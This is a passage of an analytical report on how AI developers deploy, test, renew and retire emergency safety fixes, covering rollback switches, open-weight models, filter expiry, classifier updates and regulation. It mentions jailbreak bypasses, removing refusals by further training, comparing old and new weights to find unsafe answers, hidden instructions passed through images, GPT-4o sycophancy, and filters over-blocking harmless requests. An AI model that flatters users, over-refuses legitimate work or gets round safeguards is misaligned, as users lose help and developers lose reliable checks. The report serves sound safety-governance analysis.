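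Refusing all requests when the control system fails is sensible for research, where a lost day of training harms nobody, but in a public service it would turn a fault in the safety switch into an outage for everyone. OpenAI (2024) reported that one faulty internal change, meant to improve monitoring of its computers, disrupted all of its services for more than four hours on December 11, 2024. A developer should therefore test its rollback switch regularly on a small part of the traffic, so that an emergency isn't the first time it uses the switch.

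### Models that anyone can download

This central control does not extend to a model whose weights anyone can download. Snowflake scheduled Claude Opus 4 for removal along with OpenAI OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights. Snowflake could stop serving both, but anyone with a copy of the OpenAI model can keep running it.

People who run their own copies can ignore a new version or go back to an old one at any time, so they have both of the Windows user's powers in full. They can also leave out a safety classifier that the developer recommends, or train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can publish corrected weights but cannot make anyone install them.

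Many people use such models through a hosting company, which can apply the fix for its own customers. Suppose hosts handle 90% of the ordinary use of a model that gives wrong painkiller doses. If they all install the corrected version, most patients are protected. If the flaw instead lets people obtain instructions for a nerve agent, the same update prevents little of the harm, because an attacker can download the old weights. The value of *a* from the earlier comparison of groups, which is the share of the harm that the fix reaches, is then close to zero.

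Publishing the corrected weights could even help attackers, who could give the old and corrected models the same prompts and look for answers that only the old one provides. Microsoft withheld security fixes from its volunteer testers for a similar reason. A developer might do better to give hosts the corrected weights privately a few days before publishing them, though the old copies would remain usable.

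Downloadable weights do help careful users. A hospital can check one version against its own records and keep it for years, regardless of when the developer retires it. Customers of hosted models can keep using a retired version only if the developer makes an exception. OpenAI may sell some of them dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and may offer old ones again, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. In both cases the developer still holds the weights and can put a new safeguard in front of them.

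## Replacing the emergency fix with a tested one, and keeping a record

Once an emergency fix works, the engineers return to their earlier projects, and the lightly tested filter keeps running. Under the two-channel proposal, the developer would then finish the tests and either merge the fix into the general channel or withdraw it, though this last step is easy to put off.

### Why a temporary fix tends to stay

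Often nobody has the job of removing the fix. Engineers also have a reason to leave it in place, because whoever removes a filter will get the blame if an attack follows, while nobody gets blamed if the filter is still stopping a nurse from looking up a dose six months later.

Later changes also come to depend on the fix. Suppose a developer puts a classifier in front of a model to stop a jailbreak, then trains the next version and tests it with the classifier running. The jailbreak fails, but the developer can't tell whether the new weights resist it or the classifier blocked it. If someone removes the classifier a year later, the flaw may reappear in a model that passed every test.

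False positives become harder to notice because people adapt to them. In a hypothetical example, a filter blocks 10,000 harmless chemistry questions a day in its first week, and 200 users complain. Two months later, many teachers and students have switched to another company's model. The filter now blocks 3,000 questions a day and draws 20 complaints. Complaints have fallen by 90%, although the filter hasn't changed. Fallback also hides the damage, because blocked users still get an answer, though a worse one.

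A fix can also outlast the danger. Take the earlier fix that prevents 8 units of harm a day but costs 3 in blocked harmless requests. Suppose the harm halves every 30 days because other freely available models are catching up. After *t* days, the fix is worth keeping only if

8 × 2<sup>−*t*/30</sup> > 3,

which holds for about 42 days. In those six weeks, the fix does a net 89 units of good. If it stays for the rest of the year, it does a net 840 units of harm. Where the danger doesn't fade, as with instructions for a nerve agent, the developer should keep the fix and work on reducing its false positives.

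### Emergency changes in IT departments

ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, has a category for emergency changes, such as a repair that ends an outage. A smaller group than usual can approve these changes, and staff may shorten the tests and put off some of the paperwork. Staff are still expected to complete the record and review the change once the service is running again.

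ITIL also separates an incident, which is a disruption, from a problem, which is its underlying cause. Staff can close the incident as soon as a workaround restores the service, but the problem stays open until someone deals with the cause. An AI developer could likewise close the incident once it has blocked a jailbreak, and keep the model's tendency to answer the dangerous question as an open problem assigned to a specific person or team.

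Reviewing an emergency fix is harder for a model than for a server. An IT department can usually tell within a day whether a server is running properly, but a classifier that misses Portuguese requests seems to work until somebody tries one. The review therefore has to include the tests that the developer skipped.

### A procedure for ending a fix

On the day of the release, the developer should name one person to own the fix and set a date for it to expire. Two weeks might be enough for a line in the system prompt, and two months for a classifier. The remaining tests should start at once, and the owner has to decide what to do with the fix by the expiry date. The examples in the table continue the invented case of a system prompt that forbids all mention of painkiller doses.

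| Result of the full tests | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works, and its side effects are within the limit set in advance | Merge it into the next general release | Few users need doses, so the ban joins the standard prompt |
| The fix works but blocks too much | Narrow it and test again | The model may quote doses, but only from the official label |
| The flaw is gone without the fix | Remove it | A retrained model gives correct doses |
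| The fix doesn't work | Replace it, and restrict access if the danger is serious | Users still get wrong doses by asking about "how many tablets" |

The owner can confirm that the flaw is gone only by switching the fix off in a test environment and retrying the original attack. The developer needs to do the same check when merging a fix by training its effect into the weights or the main classifier. Windows hotfixes didn't reach everyone until a service pack included them, but the developer of a hosted model can include a merged fix in its next ordinary release.

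For an emergency fix against misuse, the expiry date should force a decision on whether to renew it. Having the fix switch itself off would ensure that nobody forgets it, but the flaw would reopen on a fixed day, and an attacker who learned the date could wait for it. A senior manager could renew the fix for another period, but only after seeing new figures on its false positives. To get them, staff could review a random sample of blocked requests. If 300 out of 400 turn out to be harmless, the share among all blocked requests is probably between 71% and 79%.

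The developer should record what it changed, which tests it skipped, who approved the release, who owns the fix and when it expires. It should add the test results and the decision later. If it told users about the fix on the day of release, it should also tell them when the fix has ended.

These records would also help developers decide whether to skip tests in later emergencies. That decision depends partly on how often hurried fixes to AI models are defective, and nobody has good figures for this. A company that had recorded 40 such fixes and found 8 defective could estimate the rate at 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 9% to 36%. Several companies could narrow that range by pooling their records.

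### How Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards

Anthropic's biology update of August 7, 2026 shows how a developer can replace a crude safeguard with a more precise one. Anthropic had chosen the original broad block before launch, not as an emergency fix, and knew it would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

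The company's assessments had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. But harmful and useful requests in biology often look alike. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

The rewritten rules describe harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on them. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. Users can now get help with lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5.

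If the new classifier blocks nothing that the old one allowed, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks means that Anthropic now lets through most of the biology requests it blocked at launch. The company did not publish how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't judge how much the change reduced safety.

The update came 59 days after launch, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days. Even a well-staffed company that had planned the work from the start needed about two months. A team that writes a filter overnight has no such plan, so it should set the filter's expiry date before its members return to other work.

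### What became of the June classifier

When Anthropic released its emergency cybersecurity classifier, it promised to refine the classifier and reduce false positives. It seems to have done so with its next model, Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026, two months after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5.

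Part of the drop came from a change in policy. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but still doesn't allow it to write exploits for them. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported had mostly produced lists of vulnerabilities, so the new policy permits much of what Anthropic had trained the June classifier to block.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new model, adds that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the emergency classifier existed. This suggests that the extra blocks from June are gone, at least overall. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of these each classifier blocked. Sampling from other models is sensible because Fable 5's users may already have stopped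 asking the questions it blocked.

Anthropic also tested the new safeguards more fully than it could have tested an emergency fix. It ran its own tests, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

Neither document mentions the June classifier by name, so it is unclear whether Anthropic retrained it, merged it into a larger one or dropped it. Programmers who stayed on Fable 5 may still have it, because Anthropic announced the cybersecurity change only for Fable 5.1, although it applied its new biology safeguards to both models. A public note on what happened to the emergency fix would have settled both points.

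### What current rules require after release

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary framework that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it writes a report on each model explaining why the model's most serious risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a near miss.

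If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The measure has no exception for emergencies. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the EU's AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must still complete the assessment before release.

An emergency classifier that only adds blocks would rarely weaken the case that a model is safe, so the company could probably release it at once. Retraining the weights is more likely to require the full assessment, which is reasonable because retraining is also the change most likely to have unexpected effects. Removing an emergency classifier could also require an assessment if the company relies on it in its report. That requirement guards against careless removal, but it also gives a busy company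 another reason to leave the fix in place.

In one situation, the Code comes close to requiring tests after an emergency fix. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must take measures such as restricting access or adding safeguards, then reassess the risks before proceeding. This requirement applies only to large-scale dangers, so it would not cover a filter that stops nurses from finding doses.

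OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. After investigating an incident, OpenAI works towards longer-term solutions to its causes and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. The framework has no emergency exception and no firm duty to test a fix afterwards. It covers only risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so the repair of GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably have fallen outside it.

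California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a developer's published framework must address when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Developers therefore have considerable room to decide which changes count, and a new system prompt or classifier probably would not count.

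Neither state's law appears to contain an emergency exception for these reports. Developers have little need for one, since they can publish the report with the change. The laws also don't appear to require developers to test an emergency fix after releasing it.

Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). New York will allow 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A jailbreak that the developer blocks before anyone is hurt would probably not count as an incident, so the authorities might never hear of the fix. New York could require more later, because a new office in its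 Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to an authorised medical device. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can later make the changes it covers without another review.

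In its final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the specific changes they expect to make, set out how they will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. A company whose software looks for tumours in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the company could not release a version that fell below that rate.

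An AI developer could draw up a similar plan for its safeguards, with or without a regulator. The plan might cover moving a classifier's threshold within a set range, retraining a classifier on a newly reported jailbreak, or sending queries on one topic to a weaker model. For each kind of change, it would name the tests, the pass marks and the person who can approve the release. The developer could prepare the test sets and practise running them in advance.

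The benefit can be large if the tests become much shorter. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that does 10 units of harm a day, waiting five days for the full tests allowed 40 units of preventable harm, while skipping them added an expected loss of 26. Suppose a plan includes tests that take six hours and leave a 10% chance of a defect, compared with 7% after the full tests. Waiting six hours allows 2 units of harm, and the extra 3 percentage points of risk add an expected 6 units (0.03 × 100 × 2). The total is 8, far lower than either alternative, and everyone gets the fix the same day.

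For routine repairs, such a plan therefore looks better than a restricted channel, provided the short tests are nearly as good as the full ones. The developer can check this only by running the full tests afterwards and recording what the short ones missed.

The plan's main limit is that an emergency may need a kind of repair nobody foresaw, though the developer doesn't have to predict the flaw itself. Anthropic could easily have planned to retrain its cybersecurity classifier against a new bypass. But suppose attackers discover that a model will pass hidden instructions to other AI systems through the pictures it draws. Stopping this might take a new kind of image filter, for which the developer has no test set or pass mark.

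Even a foreseeable repair can lack the right test. OpenAI could have planned for system prompt edits that change a model's tone, but in April 2025 it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so following the plan would not have shown whether the edit worked.

Besides plans, the same 2022 act of Congress requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones "as soon as possible out of cycle". It does not specify whether manufacturers must send those urgent patches to every hospital at once or to a few first.
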